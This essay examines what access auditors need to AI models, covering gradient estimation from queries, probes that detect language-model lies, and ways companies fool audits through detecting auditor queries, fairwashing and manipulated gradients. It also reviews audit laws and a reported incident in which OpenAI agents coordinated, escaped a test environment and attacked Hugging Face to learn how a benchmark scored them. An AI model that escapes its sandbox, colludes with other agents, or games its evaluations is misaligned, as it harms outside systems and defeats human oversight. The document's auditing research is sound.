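| Mistral 24B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored lower (0.90) than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.92). Most of this gap comes from Qwen. The two options tied for Gemma, and the extra transcripts helped more than the hidden layer for Mistral. A rule about access based on one language model could therefore be wrong for another.

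The hidden layer closest to the output was the most useful. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

These high scores apply only to the kind of lie in the training data. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. In one unfamiliar setting, the model denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it deliberately chose the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 in this second setting, no better than guessing, compared with 0.57 and 0.56 when they had only text and log-probabilities. For probes with access to hidden layers, more transcripts slightly lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies.

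Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe partly learned to recognise the effect of a system prompt containing an instruction to deceive. The hidden layers would contain traces of that prompt even though the probe was never given its text. If so, some of the benefit of access in the table comes from detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

### From activations to gradients

The probes in these experiments received activations, not gradients, so the results do not show how much an exact or estimated gradient would have helped. They still allow some cautious inferences. A fairness gap depends only on the outputs, so gradients could at most reduce the number of queries needed to measure it. For swapped responses and lies, much of the improvement came from internal values that an ordinary query does not return, and an auditor would still lack them even with a perfect input gradient.

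In a network of rectified linear units, the exact gradient depends on which units the input switches on, so it could also reveal that the developer computed it on a substitute input. But an auditor who estimates the gradient from queries relies on the replies being honest. If the developer swaps those replies too, the estimate will not describe the model.

### Models that recognise an auditor's queries

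The altered records that LIME and KernelSHAP send to a model often look unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a company can exploit this with a model of the form

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased model the company wants to use, and ψ is a harmless model it wants the auditor to see. To separate the two kinds of input, Slack and colleagues trained a random forest on real records and copies altered the way LIME or SHAP alters them. The two are not difficult to tell apart. *SHLIME* (2025) repeats the comparison on records of criminal defendants and finds LIME's altered copies clearly distinguishable from the real data.

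Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets. The biased models based their decisions on race or sex alone, while the harmless model used one unrelated feature.

| Dataset | Cases where LIME no longer ranked race or sex first | Cases where SHAP no longer did | Real decisions unchanged by the attack on SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
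| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME left all the real decisions unchanged, but the attack on SHAP did not. The forest misclassified some real records as altered, so the company's model changed its decision in up to a quarter of real cases. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless model used two features, with race dropping from first place in only 67 to 71 per cent of cases. SHAP's attributions have to add up to the change in output, which tends to spread credit over several features.

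The attack depends on recognising the auditor's inputs. A model designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so one defence is to use several methods without announcing them. Another is to keep each query realistic, for example by changing only the applicant's sex in a genuine application. Raising Ana's income by $400 to estimate a gradient also produces an ordinary application, but some path-based methods add heavy noise that makes their queries unrealistic.

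A company could still recognise an audit that uses realistic inputs, because estimating the gradient for one colour image can take 150,000 near-identical queries. Slack and colleagues used a recogniser that judged each record separately, so their results do not show how well a company could detect a series of such queries.

### Manipulated gradients

An exact gradient depends only on the model's behaviour immediately around the real input, so a company cannot distort it by answering distant inputs differently. But it can distort the gradient in other ways. In the example from Anders and colleagues, a bank added a tax term to its model, which changed no real decision but made gender look negligible in the exact gradient.

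Changes to the input can have a similar effect. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes how an attacker can turn an image's explanation map into any map they choose by altering the image so slightly that a person hardly notices. The paper also proves a limit on this manipulation. The limit grows with the curvature of the model's output and with the distance between the original and altered images. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) finds that gradient-based explanations of language models can be highly misleading in the worst case.

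The loan model illustrates why curvature matters. Suppose the lender subtracts the tiny ripple

0.0001 × sin(1000(x₁ − 40))

from the probability of approval, where x₁ is income in thousands of dollars. No applicant's probability changes by more than 0.0001. But at Ana's income of $40,000, the ripple changes the exact income rate from 0.0125 to −0.0875, so a higher income appears to hurt her. An auditor with query access who raises her income by $1,000 still gets 0.0124, which is almost correct.

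In this case, the query-based estimate is more reliable than the exact gradient because its step is much wider than the ripple. An auditor with the weights can get the same protection by averaging exact gradients over nearby incomes, as SmoothGrad does. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* also reports that smoothing makes explanations more robust. Smoothing would not help against the bank's tax term, which has the same slope everywhere.

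### Explanations supplied by the company

A company may offer to explain its own decisions, which saves the auditor from estimating anything. But the company can then choose the explanation that makes it look best, which is called fairwashing. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduces LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for simple rule lists that closely match a model's decisions but appear fairer than the model. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations can also fit later decisions they were not built to explain, and can work for other models. They conclude that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

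Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a dishonest company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. The company makes a discriminatory decision, then finds a legitimate model that gives the same answer for this person and explains that model instead. With yes-or-no decisions, half of all possible legitimate models agree with any given answer, so a suitable one always exists. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect this deception from a single explanation.

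More queries can expose a false explanation. If a club turns someone away, citing their shoes, but admits someone else in the same shoes, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they match on every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. Every discriminatory model has at least one such pair, but in the worst case an auditor would have to search the entire input space to find one.

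They used neural networks trained on the German loan data to measure how rare these pairs are. They took real applicants and replaced four sensitive features (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner) with those of other real applicants. Replacing all four changed 4.25 per cent of decisions. Replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent.

Le Merrer and Trédan's detection rates imply that finding a pair with 99 per cent confidence takes about 106 tests if all four features change and about 1,700 if only sex and marital status change. They report 160 and 2,555, which are the numbers for 99.9 per cent confidence. They consider the number of tests a serious obstacle for individual users, whom a company may block for sending too many queries. For a professional auditor with permission to query the model, the number is small, far below the number of queries needed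 to estimate one gradient for a large image. But finding no pairs does not prove that there are none, and the test works only if the company answers the queries honestly.

### Answers prepared for the auditor

A company can also run one model for its customers and give auditors an interface to a fairer one. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only this interface cannot detect the deception if the answers meet the fairness standard. Extra queries don't help, because they only measure the auditors' version more precisely.

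Their solution is to compare the audit interface with a source that the company does not control in the same way, such as the website its customers use. If the auditor can match cases exactly, a single contradiction exposes the company. But the match is often imperfect. For example, a job application form may show only a name, while the audit interface lists the applicant's sex.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this problem with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model predicted this for women at only 24 per cent of the rate for men, and the simulated company changed enough answers for women to reach the required 80 per cent. Guessing sex from first names was 94.2 per cent accurate. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, it detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time. More cross-checks improved detection but left fewer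 queries for measuring fairness.

The auditor has to find out independently how accurate the name guesses are. Otherwise the company could understate their accuracy and pass off its manipulation as ordinary mismatches. The customer website must also treat the auditor like any other visitor.

An auditor without a second interface may be able to compare the company's answers with labelled cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that public data cannot prevent manipulation, because the company can choose answers that both fit the data and look fair. Private data works better because the company has to change some of its answers to appear fair, which usually makes more of them wrong on the auditor's cases.

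Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 in experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities. Companies could still hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, except when the task was to recognise a smile, where the amount they could hide fell to zero. Recognising a smile is easy, so even a few extra errors look suspicious. On harder tasks, models that have not been manipulated also make many errors, so some manipulation remained undetectable.

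Auditors often cannot choose how many queries they make. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) notes that the auditor and the platform would agree on a limited query budget before the audit. According to the 2023 paper on comparing sources, the 2024 paper found that some models are harder to audit under manipulation than others, and that choosing queries cleverly does not make up for the difference.

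### Which model did the auditor inspect?

White-box access solves part of this problem. An auditor who holds the weights and the surrounding software can run any input privately, so the company cannot prepare special answers. The auditor can also look for a component that separates real records from altered ones. A manipulation built into the model itself, such as the bank's tax term, remains, but the auditor has more ways to investigate it.

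None of this shows that customers receive decisions from the same model. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, swaps were detectable in the hidden layers because the activations came from the wrong input. A lender could instead run a separate, fair model on Ana's real application and return that model's activations, which would be consistent with both her application and the reply. The risk is greater when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and runs the auditor's analyses, because the auditor must then also trust the gradients the developer returns.

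An auditor can use ordinary queries to check whether the deployed model matches the one inspected. The auditor runs the inspected model on a random sample of realistic applications, submits the same applications through the customer website, and compares the decisions. If the two models disagree on 1 per cent of such applications, a sample of 300 will reveal at least one difference with 95 per cent probability. The sample size needed does not depend on the size of the model or the number of input features.

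The comparison is less sensitive to rare differences. If the models disagree in only one case in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 applications for the same probability of finding a difference. Language models are harder to compare because their replies can vary at random, and hidden prompts and filters can change the replies even when the weights are the same. The auditor would have to test the whole deployed system and compare sets of replies.

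Cryptography could provide stronger evidence. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its model and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. The proof would show that the model with that fingerprint made the decision, without revealing the weights. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) write that existing cryptographic systems for fairness audits are more intrusive and technically restrictive, and have yet to be adopted. The paper on comparing sources adds that current regulation does not support zero-knowledge proofs.

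*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, in which an auditor wants to check a company's claim about its model's average score with few evaluations of its own. For the auditor to detect an error of size g, the company runs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor only 1/g. For an error of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 evaluations for the company and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constants. The protocol applies to one fixed model, so the auditor still needs separate evidence that the company has deployed that model.

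The company can also replace the model after the audit, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider an inherent limit of one-time audits. An auditor who keeps a copy of the inspected model can repeat the 300-application comparison after each announced update and at random times in between.

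## What access auditors get in law and in practice

An auditor can estimate a gradient only if they can choose the inputs, see a numerical score in each reply and make enough queries. To get an exact gradient, they need the developer to compute it or let them use the weights. Most laws on AI audits grant access in general terms and leave these details to regulators, contracts or the company's goodwill. The table covers the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, New York City's Local Law 144, California's SB 53 and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives.

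| Law | Who audits | Free choice of queries | Scores | Higher rate limits | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission or its experts | Through an API | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but possible |
| Digital Services Act | Independent auditors | Tests of algorithms | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Local Law 144 | Independent auditors | No right | Past scores | No right | No right |
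| SB 53 | No audit required | No right | No right | No right | No right |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Independent auditors | If reasonably necessary | If reasonably necessary | If reasonably necessary | If reasonably necessary |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that different auditors typically have. Regulators get grey-box or white-box access, trusted third-party auditors get grey-box access, and outside researchers can only query. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes less access for third parties, with most evaluators able only to query. Even the grey-box access that Vadlamani and colleagues describe may not include activations, because the tasks they mention, assessing documentation and testing for safety or fairness problems under controlled access, don't require them.

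### European Union law

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

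An API would let the experts choose their own queries, but the article does not specify whether the replies must include scores or how many queries the experts can make. The Commission can probably obtain gradients through "further appropriate technical means", since a developer can compute them on its own servers and return them through an interface. Source code alone would not be enough, because computing a gradient also requires the trained weights. The Act leaves the details to the Commission's implementing rules, which could settle these points.

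The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. National authorities can obtain documentation and the data used for training and testing, through an API where appropriate. They can obtain source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have either exhausted the tests that the data and documentation allow or found those tests insufficient.

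The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Under the Commission's detailed rules for these audits, the auditor's methods include experiments and checks on algorithmic systems. An auditor could, for example, give a video recommender two viewing histories that differ by one video and compare the recommendations. The Commission can also order a platform to provide access to its algorithms and explain them.

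Under the same Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request platform data to study systemic risks. Records of past recommendations are much less useful than queries for estimating a gradient, because the researcher cannot choose the inputs. Like the auditors in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's study, the researcher has to hope the records contain suitable cases.

### Access levels and the Code of Practice

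Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what this means in practice. It recognises three standards: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each (AL1, AL2 and AL3). They consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

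*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about the whole company, and each level requires more access than the one before. The table shows, for both scales, the lowest level at which an auditor would get each type of access.

| Access | Charnock and colleagues | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
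|---|---|---|
| Queries to several versions of the model | AL1 | AAL-1 |
| Log-probabilities | AL2 | AAL-1 |
| Raw scores | AL3 | AAL-1 |
| Some other internal values | AL3 | AAL-2 |
| Gradients | AL3 | AAL-3 |
| Number of queries | Not specified | "Permissive" limits from the start |

The scales differ most on scores, which matter a lot for estimating gradients. In the example of Ana's application to a language model, an auditor with AL1 access would have to sample about 25,600 answers to detect the effect of another $1,000 of income, while two queries might be enough with log-probabilities. AAL-1 includes raw scores even though *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this level black-box, so two auditors with "black-box access" could need very different numbers of queries for the same estimate.

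AL2 would also let auditors fine-tune the model on their own data, which would tell them something about its parameter gradients. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible because they think that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. Developers have offered its main components to outsiders at various times. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the UK and US government AI institutes scores from their safety filters. An evaluator can use these scores to measure how much each edit to a prompt changes the filter's response.

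In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues describe AL3 as experimental because no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They worry that activations and gradients could help someone reverse-engineer the model, but note that providing them through an API would reduce this risk.

Neither scale sets a minimum number of queries. In practice, the number auditors can make depends on the rate limit and the length of the evaluation. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but external evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At one query a second, a week allows about 605,000 queries. DBSA, the text-only method that swaps one word at a time, needs 200,040 queries for a 1,000-token prompt, so evaluators could analyse three such prompts in a week, or twelve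 in 20 business days. If a developer cut the rate limit to one query every four seconds, 20 business days would allow only as many queries as a week does at one query a second.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. They base part of AL1 on the Code's rules for monitoring a model after release, under which developers give evaluators the versions with the fewest safety measures, along with the models' written reasoning. They infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are similar.

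*Frontier AI Auditing* also estimates how long audits would take and what they would cost. An AAL-1 audit would take a few weeks to a few months and cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit would take months and cost $1 million or more. AAL-3, the first level with gradients, would involve several years of continuous oversight at several million dollars a year. It might be ready in early 2027 if companies and auditors invested heavily. AAL-4, which adds checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections, might follow in late 2027. Most of the cost at the higher levels probably comes from monitoring the company's training runs, deployments and decisions, because gradients take little compute once an auditor can use the weights.

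The lower levels do little to protect auditors from a dishonest company. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word and cannot detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, they check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends test environments in which the company cannot see or influence the auditor's queries, which would make it harder for the company to prepare special answers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such system, which uses protected hardware to keep each side's information private, but only with small models that were not in production.

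### New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. When a tool gives scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

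An auditor can do these calculations from a spreadsheet of past results without sending a query. If there are too few past results, the auditor can use test data, but the law gives no right to run the tool on inputs of the auditor's choice. This access is enough because selection rates depend only on outputs. But the ratio does not show why the tool selects fewer women. The tool might penalise gaps in employment, which an auditor could check by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in that respect.

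California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an audit, and evaluators get only the access the developer agrees to provide.

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, which could alert an auditor to a problem. Goyal and colleagues criticise the law's definition of these incidents as narrow because it centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. They point out that it did not cover a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

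### The FRONTIER Act

The proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create the first federal audit requirement in the US for developers of the most advanced models. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists its introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July 2026.

The bill would require two kinds of review. The first is a yearly check by an independent auditor of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Developers would have to hire an auditor if, over three years, they have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, lists what the framework must cover, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights and decisions about deployment. An auditor could do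 much of this work from documents and interviews without studying the model itself.

The second review would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether their measures against catastrophic risk are adequate. The organisation would monitor the developer continuously and report at least every six months. It would have more reason to examine the model, because a developer can follow its framework fully and still have inadequate safeguards.

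Both reviewers would get timely access to the records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. "Systems" could include the running model, so a reviewer could argue for log-probabilities, a higher rate limit or gradients. The developer could reply that the reviewer doesn't need them. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the second kind of review. If those requirements named the types of access reviewers should receive, they could prevent many of these disputes.

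The developer could also impose security rules. In the annual compliance audit, these could include requiring auditors to work on the company's premises and limiting note-taking and copying. A ban on copying would seriously hinder gradient estimation, because the auditor has to store every input and reply. The company would then have to provide a computer on which the auditor could store this data and do the calculations.

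Security rules for the licensed organisations would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The organisations' reports would have to describe any material limits on access, so readers could learn of a company's refusal to provide gradients if the reviewer considered it material. A developer that broke the access rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

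### METR's investigation at OpenAI

A July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents led to an unusually well-documented case of outside access. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark, some of which could not be solved as intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark scored their answers. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

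The investigators could not query the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without query access, the investigators could not estimate the model's gradients by any method, or run simple experiments such as changing the task to see whether the agents still attacked.

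OpenAI did give the investigators records of what the agents had done: more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They explained why this was a limitation, and OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit. The investigators traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in the larger set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

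These records were enough to reconstruct how the attack developed. The investigation was limited to seven agreed questions, which did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced their behaviour. To test for worse behaviour, an investigator would need to run the model in altered situations. Explaining the role of training would require the training data and probably parameter gradients, or at least the ability to retrain the model.

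METR did get higher rate limits, but for a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to read the transcripts. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally 400 million. At the highest limit, DBSA could analyse a 1,000-token prompt in under 40 seconds, compared with more than two days at one query a second. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI was evidently able to provide a very large query budget on short notice, so public API rate limits are a poor guide to what a developer could offer an auditor.

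Relying on GPT-5.6 Sol carried risks because the model made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and because about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of it. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. A developer with the same rights could remove scores or gradients from an audit report, since these are usually non-public. It might have a genuine security reason to do so, because log-probabilities can reveal details such as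 a model's size, as Charnock and colleagues note.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but its researchers knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

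Some researchers and policymakers have proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with extensive access to its models. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few such evaluators with a larger group of outside auditors who would have less access but more independence. METR's visits had some features of both arrangements. Its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and read unredacted reasoning that outsiders rarely see, but they could run fewer experiments on the model they were investigating than any API customer can run on a public model.

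## Does gradient recovery weaken the case for white-box access?

Casper and colleagues argue that close scrutiny of an AI system requires white-box access. Their argument has three main premises:

- Rigorous audits need methods that work on a model's internals, such as gradient-guided attacks, interpretability tools and fine-tuning.
- Queries cannot supply what these methods need, or can supply it only inefficiently.
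- Developers can give auditors this access without much added risk of a leak.

Research on query-only explanations suggests an argument in the other direction:

- The explanations that auditors find useful depend on input gradients.
- Auditors can estimate input gradients from queries at a bearable cost.
- Companies will allow that many queries, because queries keep the model secret.

Even if the argument from gradient recovery succeeded, it would answer only part of the case for white-box access. Casper and colleagues list five kinds of test that auditors cannot run with queries and probabilities alone: gradient-based attacks, hybrid attacks that combine these with other searches, attacks on activations, the study of internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning. An accurate input gradient would help with the gradient-based and hybrid attacks. The other tests need activation gradients, parameter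 gradients or the internal values themselves.

### Audits that queries can settle

Some audits don't require access to a model's internals. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model itself. Only the trained model shows how the system behaves, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. They conclude that every auditor should get at least query access to the trained model.

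Cen and Alur treat query access as a minimum that is not always enough. Auditors can't learn from queries what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and some audits also need log-probabilities or other internal information. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training pipeline. For New York City's hiring audits, which compare selection rates, they see no clear need for anything beyond queries. Google went further in its 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act, saying there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

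Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much access it needs. The auditor writes the legal requirement as a quantity g(f), which is zero or less if the model f complies. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor has to find convincing evidence that g(f) is above zero, and the company benefits from disclosing as little as possible. If the law presumes non-compliance, the company has to supply evidence of compliance and benefits from disclosing more.

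One of their examples is a fairness rule under which similar people must get similar results:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′), for every pair of applicants x and x′.

For a smooth model and straight-line distance, this means the input gradient can never be longer than L. Suppose a regulator applies the rule to the loan model and sets L at 0.03 per thousand dollars. If the law presumes compliance, an auditor can prove a violation with one pair of applicants who break the limit, which takes two queries once the auditor knows which pair to check. If the law presumes non-compliance, someone has to show that the limit holds for every possible pair of applicants. Without further assumptions about the model, no finite number of queries or exact gradients can show this.

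An auditor with the weights can easily prove that the gradient is never longer than 0.028, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25 and the weight vector (0.05, −0.10) has length 0.112.

Casper and colleagues argue more generally that queries can show that a failure exists, but an auditor who understands the computation inside a model can also gather evidence that a failure does not exist. I think this is the strongest argument for white-box access, and better gradient estimates don't answer it. But auditors mostly can't gather such evidence for big models yet. The same calculation on a deep network usually gives a limit too loose to be useful, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet scaled up thorough analysis of a network's mechanisms.

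### What queries can replace

Casper and colleagues write that many query-based attacks estimate gradients inefficiently. This hardly matters for a credit application with 20 fields, where an estimate takes few queries. A large colour image takes many, although a rough estimate from fewer queries may be good enough to suggest what to test next. Ordinary queries do not determine the gradient at all for a language model's embeddings, or for any model's activations and weights. Their premise that queries fall short is therefore wrong for many credit models, partly right for image classifiers, and right for most of the gradients that matter in a language model.

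The claim that useful explanations depend on input gradients is also doubtful. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question and then query the model about it directly, which can work better than a complex attribution. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that this inference is unsafe. The researchers could instead have removed the rule and recalculated the result. This helps auditors with query access, but it weakens the argument from recovery, because an auditor who can test a change directly may not need a gradient at all.

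Queries have also done better than expected at exposing hidden behaviour in language models, as in the auditing benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues. The best query-only tools had an advantage mostly on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On these models, a tool that prompts the model to continue raw text, without the usual chat format, raised the investigating agent's success rate to 86.6 per cent when the models had the weaker training against confessing and 82.6 per cent when they had the stronger training. On models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training, the query-only tools lost most of their advantage. White-box tools did not solve these cases either. One, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

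Casper and colleagues could reply that white-box methods find different failures. Gradient-guided searches often produce prompts that look like gibberish to people, which a search through natural-sounding text would be very unlikely to find. They also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from using an open model's gradients to create prompts that attack it, then trying the same prompts on the closed models.

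An auditor with only query access can use this technique too, so it partly makes up for missing gradients. If a borrowed prompt breaks the closed model, the auditor has found a real failure, but the auditor learns little if the prompt doesn't work, because one designed with the closed model's own gradients might still succeed.

### Queries and gradients both reveal the model

Companies object to deeper access mainly because they want to protect trade secrets and prevent theft. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists information a developer may want to keep private, including the weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to train for the most advanced models, and architectural details that would help a competitor. Leaked weights could also help criminals misuse a model. Casper and colleagues add that companies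 have a less respectable motive, since a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. Security measures would not remove that objection.

Ordinary queries can also reveal confidential details of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the public API to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, up to certain symmetries, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of values it uses to represent each token internally, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

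The attack recovered only a small part of each model, but it depended on numerical outputs and controls that are also useful to auditors. Companies therefore have a security reason to restrict the outputs that make gradient estimation practical, which weakens the claim that they will freely allow the necessary queries. They may still allow these queries for a known auditor under contract, as OpenAI did when it raised METR's rate limit tenfold for a model that was already public.

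Gradients can reveal a model in fewer queries. Suppose a rival knows that the lender's model applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum. The rival can then recover the weights and the constant from Ana's probability of 0.5 and her gradient of (0.0125, −0.025). Dividing the gradient by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) gives the weights, 0.05 and −0.10, and her raw score of zero then gives the constant, −1. Without gradients, the rival could recover the same three numbers with three ordinary queries.

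*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) proves that on the order of h log h gradient queries are enough to recover a model that behaves identically to a network with one hidden layer of h rectified linear units, under mild conditions on the weights. This number does not depend on d, the number of input features. The paper also proves that ordinary queries can recover such a model by estimating each gradient with finite differences, which multiplies the number of queries by d.

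They then trained copies of image classifiers, with and without gradients from the original. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For two larger networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad made almost no difference, so a company can't protect its model by offering smoothed gradients instead of raw ones.

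These were small models by current standards. Carlini and colleagues explain that existing methods for extracting whole networks do not scale to production language models, partly because those models take tokens as input and return numbers with limited precision. An interface that returned gradients would remove some of these obstacles, but the experiments on image classifiers do not show how much of a large language model such an interface would expose.

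### One returned gradient or thousands of queries

A company deciding what to offer an auditor should compare returning a gradient with answering the queries that would replace it. The table assumes that each query returns one score and that the gradient comes with the score at the same input. It lists computation in model runs.

| Input | Numbers the auditor receives, either way | Runs for a returned gradient | Runs to estimate it |
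|---|---|---|---|
| Credit application, 20 fields | 21 | About 3 | 21 |
| 28 × 28 grey image | 785 | About 3 | 785 |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,073 | About 3 | 3,073 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,529 | About 3 | 150,529 |

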